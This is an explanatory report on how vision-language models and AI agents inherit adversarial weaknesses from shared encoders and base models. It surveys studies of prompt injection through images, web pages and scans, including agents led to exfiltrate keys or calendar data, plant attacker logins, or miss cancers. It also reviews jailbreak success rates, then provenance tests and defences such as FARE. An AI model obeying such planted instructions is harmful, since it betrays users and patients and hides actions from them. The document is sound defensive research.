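In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks with 200 tasks they wrote for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own listing or post. They might try to make the agent misreport an item's price, put the item in the basket or leave a review. An altered photograph fills less than 5 per cent of the screenshot, and no colour value in it changes by more than 16 of 256 levels.

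Wu and colleagues treat the agent as a chain of components and give each connection between them a value:

λ = share of outputs that would achieve the attacker's goal if the next component followed them perfectly

Suppose 80 per cent of picture captions mislead the agent, and the agent acts on half of those. Then λ is 0.8 after the captioning step and 0.4 after the agent's decision, so the decision step blocks half of the attacks that reach it.

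Some of the agents use a separate open model to caption the pictures for the main model. The table shows results for agents run by GPT-4o.

| What the attacker changes | Captions that mislead | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | – | 40% |
| Photograph, using the captioning model's weights | 92% | 31% |
| Photograph, using public CLIP encoders; GPT-4o writes the captions | 38% | 19% |
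| Photograph, using public CLIP encoders; no captions | – | 10% |

The second row is the clearest case of an application inheriting a model's weakness, because the agent uses the captioning model as published. GPT-4o acted on about a third of the misleading captions even though it could also see the screenshot. This attack almost stopped working when Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each picture itself and override any conflicting text. That is good evidence that the captioning model was the cause, because the change removed its influence and left most of the agent as it was.

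The last two rows show that the attack transfers from CLIP to GPT-4o, but because GPT-4o's encoder is unknown, they don't show that it inherited the weakness from CLIP. The attack's success also depends on the page. In a simulated test, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time with a small picture beside text that described the original picture, and 55 per cent of the time with a much larger picture and no such text. Mobile apps often show one large picture at a time, so they may be easier targets.

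All these rates assume that the agent sees the altered item. Wu and colleagues picked tasks that an agent could complete without an attack and started each one on the page with the altered text or picture. The models are also old. The attack through the captioning model succeeded 67 per cent of the time on GPT-4V, and its successor GPT-4o did much better. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritise instructions from its developer and user over text from elsewhere.

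A component that checks the agent's work can reduce an attack's success, but it can also increase it if the component relies on the same misleading input as the agent. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a model that reviews what the agent did and can make it try again. With accurate captions, the evaluator reduced the attack's success rate from 31 to 25 per cent. When it received the same misleading captions as the agent, the success rate rose to 36 per cent, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones.

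### Agents that control a whole computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents that can also type commands into a terminal. While doing a harmless job, such as writing a short work log, each agent visited a web page containing a patch meant to make it copy a private key, change a settings file, delete a folder or stop a service. The attacker had the weights of the model that ran each agent but couldn't change the agent's instructions or software. All tests ran in isolated virtual machines.

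The researchers tested five models on 120 cases each. They counted how often the model's output contained the attacker's command, how often the agent's software accepted it as an action, and how often the computer's state changed.

| Model running the agent | Command in output | Accepted as action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
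| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the command every time but never carried it out, so it looks like the most vulnerable model in the first column and the safest in the last. It failed because it made mistakes such as clicking in the wrong place or repeating actions, not because a safeguard stopped it. A more capable version might carry out the command, much as models that are "safe by accident" in conversation may become less safe when they understand more.

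Liu and colleagues describe some failures in which the model produced the command in offline tests but not when the patch reached it through a browser, so the fall from the first column to the second doesn't mean that the agents' software blocked the other commands. Rendering and cropping the page can change the patch enough to stop it working. In a separate test, the patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the position where the researchers had trained it, but in none of 96 attempts at nearby positions. An attacker would therefore need to predict the victim's page layout quite precisely.

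In one successful attack, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to its original job of installing a program. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would not have noticed the attack.

Liu and colleagues conclude that connecting a general model such as Qwen3.5 to a computer produces an agent that inherits the risk. That seems right about the attacker's command, because the model itself produces it when it sees the patch. But the application gives the agent the ability to run the command. Every agent in this study already had that ability, because even the harmless jobs required a terminal. It is also unknown whether a patch made on a base model would work on an agent derived from it, because Liu and colleagues made every patch on the model they attacked.

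Attackers who put readable instructions on a page don't need the model's weights. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested such attacks with 306 cases on five platforms. The attacks succeeded up to 51 per cent of the time on agents that control a computer and up to 100 per cent on agents that control only a browser. These are the highest rates in the study, so they don't describe a typical agent.

### Cases in commercial products

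Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploads a picture that looks harmless, but the rescaled version that reaches the model contains an instruction. The program doesn't show a preview of the rescaled picture, so the user never sees the instruction. In the demonstration, the instruction made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects programs. The default settings for that connection approved every action automatically.

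The model's tendency to follow instructions written in a picture probably comes from Gemini itself, although the demonstration didn't test Gemini outside the program. The automatic approval and the missing preview are failures in how the program integrated the model. If the program had asked for approval, the user would have had a chance to stop the email, whatever the model had read.

In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep announced an attack called InkJect. According to Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, DeepKeep hid instructions in pictures in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep says the attack works on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4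 Mini and GPT-5.2, and that scanners that look for text in images did not detect the hidden instructions.

The announcement gives no success rates, number of attempts or comparison with the same instructions typed as text. DeepKeep told both companies, but the article includes no reply from either. There seems to be no public technical report or independent test. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the problem, since its technology chief says businesses need "purpose-built security" for AI. FigStep and *VPI-Bench* had already shown that models can obey words in pictures, so the basic claim is plausible, but calling it a new class of vulnerability is harder to justify.

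If the claim is right, a coding tool built on one of the four models could obey the same instructions as that model. Whether the hidden login reaches a live website depends on the application, for instance on whether it publishes code without review.

Some agent failures involve no mistake by the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension. The extension starts some built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check that a person made the click. Another extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The flaw would remain even if the model interpreted every picture perfectly, so the application introduces this failure.

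### Instructions hidden in cancer images

In a hospital, the victim may be a patient who never uses the model. Someone could alter a scan on its way from an outside clinic, or use a malicious browser extension to change what a doctor sends to the model. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues simulated such attacks in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), using 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue. They asked four general-purpose models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the preceding image.

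| Model | Cancers missed, no added instruction | Cancers missed, added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o found most of the cancers when it wasn't instructed to leave them out of its report, so its main problem here was following that instruction rather than failing to detect cancer. Even without an attack, the models missed too many cancers to be used unsupervised, given that the researchers had chosen images in which the cancer was highly visible. Every image showed a cancer, so the study didn't measure how often the models would report one in a healthy patient.

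The sample was also small, with only three images of each type. When the added text was faint, Claude 3 Opus missed 14 per cent of cancers, fewer than with no added instruction. Faint text is unlikely to have improved its diagnosis, so the difference is probably due to chance. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text, which a doctor could easily overlook, harmed diagnosis about as much as obvious text.

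Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested later models on 100 surgical video clips. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and forgotten gauze.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
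| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Misleading text can also be a false statement rather than an instruction. In a separate test on bleeding, Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported no bleeding in 70 per cent of clips without any, but in only 3 per cent when the video contained false text reporting bleeding. A filter that looks for commands might miss such a statement. GPT-o4-mini-high did just as badly when the false text resembled information from a medical device, which a useful surgical assistant may need to read.

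Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The misleading text caused errors in these steps too, and the researchers conclude that it disrupts perception instead of just overriding the final answer. That is possible, but a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The model could accept the false text first and then describe the blood to match. In the experiments with drones and cars, GPT-4o sometimes described the scene correctly and still followed a misleading sign.

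Neither study tested a clinical product. A hospital tool built on one of the models could inherit its tendency to rely on written text, but the tool's instructions and filters might change the result. The application again determines how much authority the model has. A false "no cancer" is more dangerous if the tool files the report itself than if a radiologist also examines the scan.

### Medical tools that share an encoder

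Pathology is a more direct test of inheritance. A digital slide of tissue is often too large for a model to process whole, so developers cut it into small squares and use a ready-made encoder to turn each square into a vector. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review of such tools, explains that training a new encoder for every dataset would take too long. CONCH, a popular encoder, was trained on over 1.17 million pairs of pathology images and captions.

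In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the encoder CONCH to compute a faint pattern, which they added to every square of each slide. They then gave the slides to SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides and uses CONCH as its encoder. They designed the pattern to disturb the encoder's vectors, not to produce a particular wrong diagnosis.

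| SlideChat's task | Accuracy, original slides | Accuracy, altered slides |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-receptor status | 79.3% | 60.6% |
| Progesterone-receptor status | 70.4% | 61.2% |
| All tasks | 54.2% | 49.1% |

The first two tasks concern markers that help doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer. The result shows that an error in the shared encoder can still affect the answer after many squares are combined and processed by the language model. However, overall accuracy fell by only about five percentage points, which gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that the errors "accumulate" along the way. SlideChat also had less accuracy to lose, because it was right only about half the time to begin with.

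Patterns also transferred between pathology encoders. Wang and colleagues made a pattern using UNI2-h and tested it on images of nine kinds of tissue, with a simple classifier on top of each encoder. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell from 97.4 to 12.3 per cent, close to the 11 per cent expected from guessing. It also fell from 97.2 to 25.5 per cent with Virchow2 and from 96.4 to 48.7 per cent with Prov-GigaPath, though neither encoder had been used to make the pattern. These encoders come from different developers, so a common weakness is a more likely explanation than an inherited one.

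*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, a 2025 preprint by Wang, Yang and colleagues, found that random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the pattern's structure must matter. The results also weaken earlier advice to use vision transformers. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) recommended them because they had resisted attacks far better than convolutional networks, but UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are all vision transformers.

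Attackers can also use encoders that aren't specialised for medicine. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four public CLIP-type encoders to alter the background of medical images without changing the diagnostically important area. A language model then scored the attacked models' answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were wrong but medically plausible. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL. On the two specialised medical models, it scored 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, so medical training alone didn't guarantee resistance.

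These scores aren't percentages of patients misdiagnosed. The main comparison is with other attacks, not with unaltered images, so some of the wrong answers might have occurred without the attack. Ghosh and colleagues write that VLMs inherit such weaknesses from their encoders, but they didn't compare targets that share an encoder with targets that don't, so their results are stronger evidence for transfer than for inheritance.

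The pathology preprint also warns that such attacks can compromise even proprietary diagnostic systems regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. It infers this from tests on seven public encoders. If a regulated product uses one of those encoders unchanged, the SlideChat result is cause for concern. But the product might use a retrained encoder, or accept images only from a hospital's own scanners, where an attacker would first have to break in.

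## How can developers test whether a failure was inherited?

A hospital that buys a regulated diagnostic product may not know whether it contains a public pathology encoder, though the maker does. Developers can be equally unsure about their own products. If the supermarket licensed its chatbot from a small firm that had fine-tuned someone else's model, the supermarket would have to identify that base model before testing whether the chatbot's failures came from it.

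### Finding the base model

Developers can start with the model card, the documentation page that accompanies most published models. It usually names the base model, but it may be wrong. In 2024, a Stanford team released a VLM called Llama3-V. A public post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, then alleged that it used the structure and code of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, the configuration files matched too. Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and made the same mistakes as the Chinese model, which had only recently been trained to read them. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the Stanford team apologised and admitted that the two models were "very similar".

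The shared mistakes were better evidence of inheritance than the shared ability to read bamboo slips, because two teams might both train a model to read them but are unlikely to end up with the same errors. Errors in counting or negation would have been much weaker evidence, because unrelated models often share them.

A developer who has the weights can compare them with the published ones. If training left the encoder frozen, its weights will match exactly. If training changed the encoder, the developer can run the same pictures through both versions and compare the vectors. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors from fine-tuned versions of the same language model align closely, unlike those from independent models. The developer should check the encoder, projector and language model separately, because they may come from different places.

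Without the weights, only the model's behaviour is available. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect model and the possible base model and record the first token of each answer. Their measure of similarity is

μ = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ all prompts

A high μ is weak evidence of inheritance by itself, since unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The test therefore repeats the comparison with several control models unrelated to the suspect, and reports a match only if the possible base model agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the possible base model on 620 and with three controls on 380, 410 and 430. The test would report a match only if 620 is significantly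 higher than 430, the highest control result.

On more than 600 text models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. Nikolić and colleagues expect it to miss heavily fine-tuned models, and they didn't design it to catch a supplier who disguises a model's origin. The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

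Other methods choose their questions more carefully. *Stemma* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders. Its score is the share of answers that match the base model's stored choices, counting each order separately. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) computes prompts that make a base model prefer certain tokens, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. It worked better than earlier methods on five base models and around 700 suspect models. Its success is modest evidence of inheritance, because the method can only work if such quirks usually survive in derived models.

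These tests compare text, so they can identify a VLM's language model but not its encoder. *SIF* (2026) tests whether a VLM service available only through an interface derives from a published model. It uses natural questions about pictures, because a dishonest supplier could detect and block strange ones, and is meant to keep the expected answers robust to fine-tuning.

Identifying a base model by its errors risks circular reasoning. If a developer decides that a chatbot contains CLIP because it shares CLIP's known failures, the developer can't also use those failures as evidence that the chatbot inherited them.

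Once the developer has identified the components, keeping an inventory avoids having to identify them again. It should list the source and exact version of each component, the parts that later training changed, and the data used. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, lets the developer check whether someone has replaced the file. The inventory should also list the prompts, filters, tools and image-scaling settings, since these can introduce failures of their own.

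### What EU law requires providers to disclose

The EU's AI Act gives some developers a right to information about the models they build on. *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give these developers documentation that lets them understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, licence and input formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

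The list doesn't include safety test results, known failures or resistance to attack. Authorities can request the results of the provider's evaluations under a separate part of Article 53, but downstream developers have no such right. A developer could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing about its known failures. That seems a reasonable reading, though it isn't explicit in the Act.

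The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for companies that sign the EU's voluntary code, is more useful for tracing. If a model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, the provider must name the original and its version, and downstream developers receive this information. Only the authorities receive evidence of authenticity, such as a checksum, and the description of the training process, which might have shown developers whether the encoder stayed frozen.

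These duties leave out many of the companies and components in a typical application:

- **Most fine-tuners.** According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small firm that sold the supermarket its chatbot would almost certainly fall below this. Computing power is also a poor guide to safety, since fairly brief fine-tuning was enough to weaken Qwen2-VL's refusals badly.
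- **Many open models.** Providers don't have to supply the documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, which it presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, don't get this exemption.
- **Encoders, probably.** As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. CLIP's encoder only produces vectors. The criterion isn't absolute, but the publisher of an encoder may well have no duties under Article 53.

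The exemption for open models does not cover every model described as open. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines exclude models whose licences allow only research, forbid redistribution or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for access. When a model qualifies, developers can test its public weights, but Article 53 does not require the provider to report the failures it already knows about.

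The rules for high-risk systems require more. Suppose a hospital turns a general assistant into a diagnostic tool that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the amended *Article 25* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the assistant's original provider must tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give it access for testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

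Suppliers of components to high-risk systems must also agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. Openly licensed components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so this duty probably wouldn't apply to a public encoder either. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages the makers of such components to publish model cards.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act doesn't specify what these agreements must contain, and that some suppliers may not have the information themselves. For instance, a hospital tool built on Microsoft's Copilot would depend on a model from OpenAI, and Microsoft may not know everything about that model. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may withdraw if the duties seem excessive. Companies including Microsoft and Apple supported the paper, although it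 describes itself as independent of them.

### Comparing three models

Once the developer knows the base model, testing the derived model requires both the base model and a control, which is a model that does the same task but comes from a different base. Ideally, the developer makes the control by fine-tuning the other base on the same data and in the same way as the derived model. The control must not contain the suspected component. For example, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo have different language models but use the same CLIP encoder, so neither would be a suitable control for an encoder error in the other.

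The developer then gives each model the same requests with and without an attack developed on the base model. The requests without the attack should still include a picture, because any picture may change the answer. The developer should compare a jailbreak image with an ordinary photograph, and an adversarial patch with a patch of random noise. If the attack also adds text, the developer should test that text with an ordinary photograph too.

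The same comparison works for failures that don't involve an attacker. The developer tests with pictures or sentences that the suspected encoder confuses, which a tool such as MultiMon can supply. The comparison doesn't work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the developer can't include the trigger in the test. In that case, the developer needs a detector such as BackdoorIDS.

| Base model | Derived model | Control | Most likely explanation |
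|---|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack works | Little effect | The derived model inherited the weakness |
| Little effect | Attack works | Little effect | Fine-tuning or integration introduced it |
| Attack works | Attack works | Attack works | Many models share it, so the test can't show inheritance |
| Attack works | Little effect | Little effect | Fine-tuning removed it, or this attack no longer fits |

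Developers can also compare the derived model with its base on ordinary photographs. If the derived model gives more harmful answers, fine-tuning has introduced a failure that needs no attacker. Comparing the control with its own base model then shows whether the fine-tuning data were responsible. If they were, the control should also give more harmful answers than its base.

A model can have both inherited and introduced weaknesses, and its overall failure rate may not show this. Ye and colleagues note that fine-tuning more of a model's weights tends to reduce safety more. Yet updating the encoder also stopped ordinary jailbreak images from working on Qwen2-VL. If extensive fine-tuning removes one set of failures and adds another of equal size, the overall rate will stay the same. The developer would notice the change only by checking which requests produced harmful answers.

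### An invented example

Suppose the supermarket tests its fine-tuned chatbot this way, using 200 requests per condition and a jailbreak image made using the base model. All figures below are invented.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary photograph | Harmful answers, jailbreak image | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 70% | 65 points |
| Derived model | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Control | 12% | 17% | 5 points |

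The image clearly works on the base model. To find out how much more it affects the derived model than an unrelated one, the supermarket subtracts the control's rise from the derived model's:

excess = (45 − 15) − (17 − 12) = 25 percentage points

The next step is to work out how much of this could be chance. If the four groups of requests are independent samples, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

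√[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 14 to 36 points. An excess of zero is well outside it.

In practice the supermarket would use the same 200 requests in every condition. The excess would still be 25 points, but the interval would change, because some requests are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from any model, and comparing each request with itself removes that variation. To make this comparison, the supermarket has to record the answer to each request, not just the totals.

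Suppose the image turned 66 of the derived model's answers from harmless to harmful and 6 the other way, a net rise of 60 out of 200. In the control, it turned 16 answers harmful and 6 harmless. For each model, the squared standard error of the rise is

(share of answers that changed − rise²) ÷ 200

which gives (0.36 − 0.09) ÷ 200 = 0.00135 for the derived model and (0.11 − 0.0025) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.00054 for the control. If the requests that changed in one model were unrelated to those that changed in the other, the standard error of the excess is √(0.00135 + 0.00054) ≈ 0.043. The interval then narrows to about 16.5 to 33.5 points. It would be narrower still if the same requests tended to turn harmful in both models, and wider if different ones did.

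Both intervals account only for how the results might vary with other requests of the same kind. The supermarket used one jailbreak image, one control and one fine-tuned model, and a second image might transfer much less well. If many of the requests are slight variations on a few questions, there are also fewer than 200 independent tests, and both intervals are too narrow.

The control is probably the weakest part of the design. Its base model might have had better safety training, in which case an excess of 25 points would partly reflect that training rather than a flaw inherited from the supermarket's base model. Using several controls helps, and the supermarket could adopt Nikolić and colleagues' rule that the result must exceed every control's.

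Developers can get more direct evidence by repairing the suspected component in the base model, fine-tuning the model again on the same data, and repeating the test. If the failure disappears and the model otherwise performs as before, the supermarket has good reason to call the failure inherited. Wu and colleagues did something similar with their shopping agent. When they replaced its captioning model, the attack through that component almost stopped working.

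### When the attack fails

Suppose instead that the jailbreak image raises the derived model's rate of harmful answers only from 15 to 16 per cent. The supermarket could conclude that this image, made on the original weights, no longer works well on the new ones, but a different attack might still work on the chatbot. After safety fine-tuning that updated Qwen2-VL's encoder, ordinary jailbreak images never worked on the model, but the Simulated Ensemble Attack usually did.

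The supermarket therefore needs a second attack, adapted to the derived model. It can compute this attack directly on the model's final weights, which gives it an advantage over an outside attacker. If the product includes a filter, the attack should also try to get past it, because real attackers will. The supermarket should also run the same method on the base model. If the attack fails there too, the method may be faulty.

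A developer who can access a model only through an interface can still adapt an attack to it. In *IDEATOR*, Wang, Li and colleagues had one VLM attack another. The attacking model proposed a picture and some text, then used the answer to revise its next attempt. They judged the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained relevant and usable harmful content. The attack succeeded on 94 per cent of 100 requests to MiniGPT-4, after an average of 5.34 queries. But MiniGPT-4 is an old model with weak refusals, and it complied with 35 per cent of the requests without any attack.

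The number of attempts strongly affects such figures. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 21 attempts per request. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 21 would succeed 66 per cent of the time. A comparison between base, derived and control models is fair only if each model gets the same number of attempts.

An adapted attack tests whether the derived model is safe, but it reveals little about where a weakness came from. Schaeffer and colleagues made working jailbreak images for every open model they attacked with full access, whatever its origin. The supermarket therefore needs the attack made on the base model as evidence of inheritance and the one made on the chatbot as evidence of safety.

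Even if the adapted attack fails, the application may still be vulnerable. If 200 independent requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (roughly 3 ÷ 200, at 95 per cent confidence). A more persistent attacker, or one with a better method, might also succeed where the test did not.

### Scoring errors and useless answers

Most developers will have another model judge the answers, and judges make mistakes. If a judge detects a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

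measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same in every condition, the measured excess is the true excess multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, a true excess of 25 points would appear as about 19. If the judge detected only 30 per cent of harmful answers (s = 0.3) and flagged no harmless ones (f = 0), the same excess would appear as 7.5 points, which this test could easily miss. Detection this poor is realistic, since the judges that Noe and colleagues tested without reference answers did about as badly.

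Errors that differ between models are worse, because they can create an excess where none exists. Fine-tuning may change how the chatbot phrases a refusal, so that a keyword test recognises the control's refusals but misses the chatbot's. The supermarket should therefore have people check a random sample of answers from every condition without knowing which model produced them. If the judge's error rates differ, it can correct each figure separately:

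true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

People should also separate useless answers from harmful ones, which a non-refusal rate doesn't do.

A model may give few harmful answers only because it can't do its job. Developers should therefore also test whether each model in the comparison can answer ordinary questions about ordinary packets and recognise what is in the pictures used for the safety test. Otherwise a control that barely understands pictures will look safe, and the derived model's excess of harmful answers will look larger than it is. The supermarket should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because a chatbot that has learned to refuse whenever it sees a picture would do well on a test containing only harmful requests.

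### Testing again after an update

The results apply only to the versions tested. If the supermarket calls a model through an interface, the provider may replace the model without changing its name or anything in the app. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so two versions with different weights can legally be one model. The provider must keep any required documentation up to date, but the supermarket should still record the exact version and repeat the tests whenever it changes.

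If the supermarket fine-tuned its own copy, an update to the published base model doesn't change the chatbot. The supermarket would have to fine-tune the new version, which could remove an old failure and introduce another. It should then rerun the saved requests and attacks, along with a new attack adapted to the updated model, because an old attack may fail only because it was tailored to the previous version. The supermarket should also test again after changing the prompt, the filters or the way the app resizes pictures.

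Two hundred requests are too few to detect a small improvement. If harmful answers fell from 15 to 10 per cent between two versions, each tested on a separate sample of 200 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 points worse to 11.5 points better. Testing both versions on the same requests would usually narrow the interval.

### What existing benchmarks measure

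Published benchmarks can supply test requests, but most compare finished models. VLJailbreakBench, which Wang and colleagues built with their automated attack, contains 3,654 combinations of pictures and text and has been used to test 11 models. On its harder part, the attacks succeeded 46.31 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 19.65 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced.

The IDEATOR study also shows why a benchmark score needs a no-attack baseline. Wang and colleagues tested three other models with the attacks they had developed against MiniGPT-4 and with attacks from MM-SafetyBench, an older benchmark that rephrases harmful requests and pairs them with related pictures.

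| Attack | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 46% | 29% | 22% |
| IDEATOR, made on MiniGPT-4 | 82% | 88% | 75% |

The MM-SafetyBench attack seems to have worked on more than a fifth of the requests to Chameleon, but most of those requests would probably have succeeded without it. The success rate was only six percentage points higher with the attack, a difference that could be chance if the test used about 100 requests.

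An attack recorded in a benchmark also can no longer adapt to the model being tested. IDEATOR revised its attempts after reading MiniGPT-4's answers, whereas every model tested on VLJailbreakBench receives the same inputs. A good score on a fixed benchmark, like a failed transferred attack, therefore leaves open whether an attack adapted to the model would succeed. Developers may have trained on the published examples or similar ones, which can improve a score without teaching the model to recognise danger, as happened with fine-tuning on VLGuard.

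In some benchmarks, the text alone reveals the danger, so a model can refuse without using the image, and the score measures text safety. Developers can use the text-only versions of the MSTS prompts to account for this, though a model may still respond safely only because it misunderstood the prompt.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Tests a whole application? | Compares base and derived models? |
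|---|---|---|---|
| MSTS | Unsafe advice when a picture and a sentence are dangerous only together | No | No |
| MSSBench | Help in safe situations and warnings in dangerous ones | No | Only if run before and after fine-tuning, as Ding and colleagues did |
| VLJailbreakBench | Harmful answers to recorded attacks | No | No |
| VPI-Bench | Agents' obedience to instructions placed on a page | Yes, in test environments | No |
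| Wu and colleagues' web tasks | Agents' actions after seeing an altered listing | Yes, in test environments | No |

None of these five both tests a whole application and compares a base model with its derivative. The closest matches to that comparison are single experiments, such as the Simulated Ensemble Attack on Qwen2-VL and the patches made on Prismatic and tested on OpenVLA. A developer can make the comparison with any of the first three benchmarks by running it on the base model, the derived model and a control.

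Testing the application takes more work, because a score for the model alone doesn't reflect the filters, tools and permissions around it. The supermarket would need a copy of its app with test accounts and a shopping basket that can't place real orders. For each test, the supermarket should record separately whether the model produced the harmful output, whether the app accepted it and whether anything in the basket changed. Checking only the computer's final state would have revealed nothing wrong with UI-TARS in the AgentHijack study.

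## Which designs reduce or catch inherited failures?

If tests show that the supermarket's chatbot inherited a failure from CLIP's vision encoder, the most direct remedy is to replace the encoder with a repaired one, which could also help every other product that uses the encoder. But the chatbot's projector and language model were trained to work with the old encoder's vectors, so they won't be able to process the repaired encoder's vectors if these are very different.

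### A repaired encoder that keeps the old vectors

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution called FARE in *Robust CLIP*. They trained a copy of CLIP's encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Training looks for the encoder φ that minimises

Σₓ max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training pictures x, and φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The maximum is over all altered versions z in which no pixel value differs from x by more than a limit ε. For each picture, the training procedure first searches for the altered version whose vector is furthest from the original vector. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance.

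Suppose the original encoder maps a picture of a packet of biscuits to the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the new encoder maps the worst altered version to (0.2, 0.9). The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. If training brings the worst version to (0.7, 0.6), the loss falls to 0.01. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted versions, so the squared distance between its new and old vectors can't exceed 0.01 either. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one without any retraining of the projector or language model.

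An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to sort altered pictures into fixed categories, but its objective does not preserve CLIP's original vectors. On unaltered pictures, the average squared distance from those vectors was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two passes through ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. This took about 0.2 per cent of the computing power used to train CLIP. They put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and changed nothing else. The first three columns of scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tests. The attacker had full access to each version of the model, including its new encoder.

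| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | No attack | Attack, limit 2/255 | Attack, limit 4/255 | Questions about text in pictures, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 37.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
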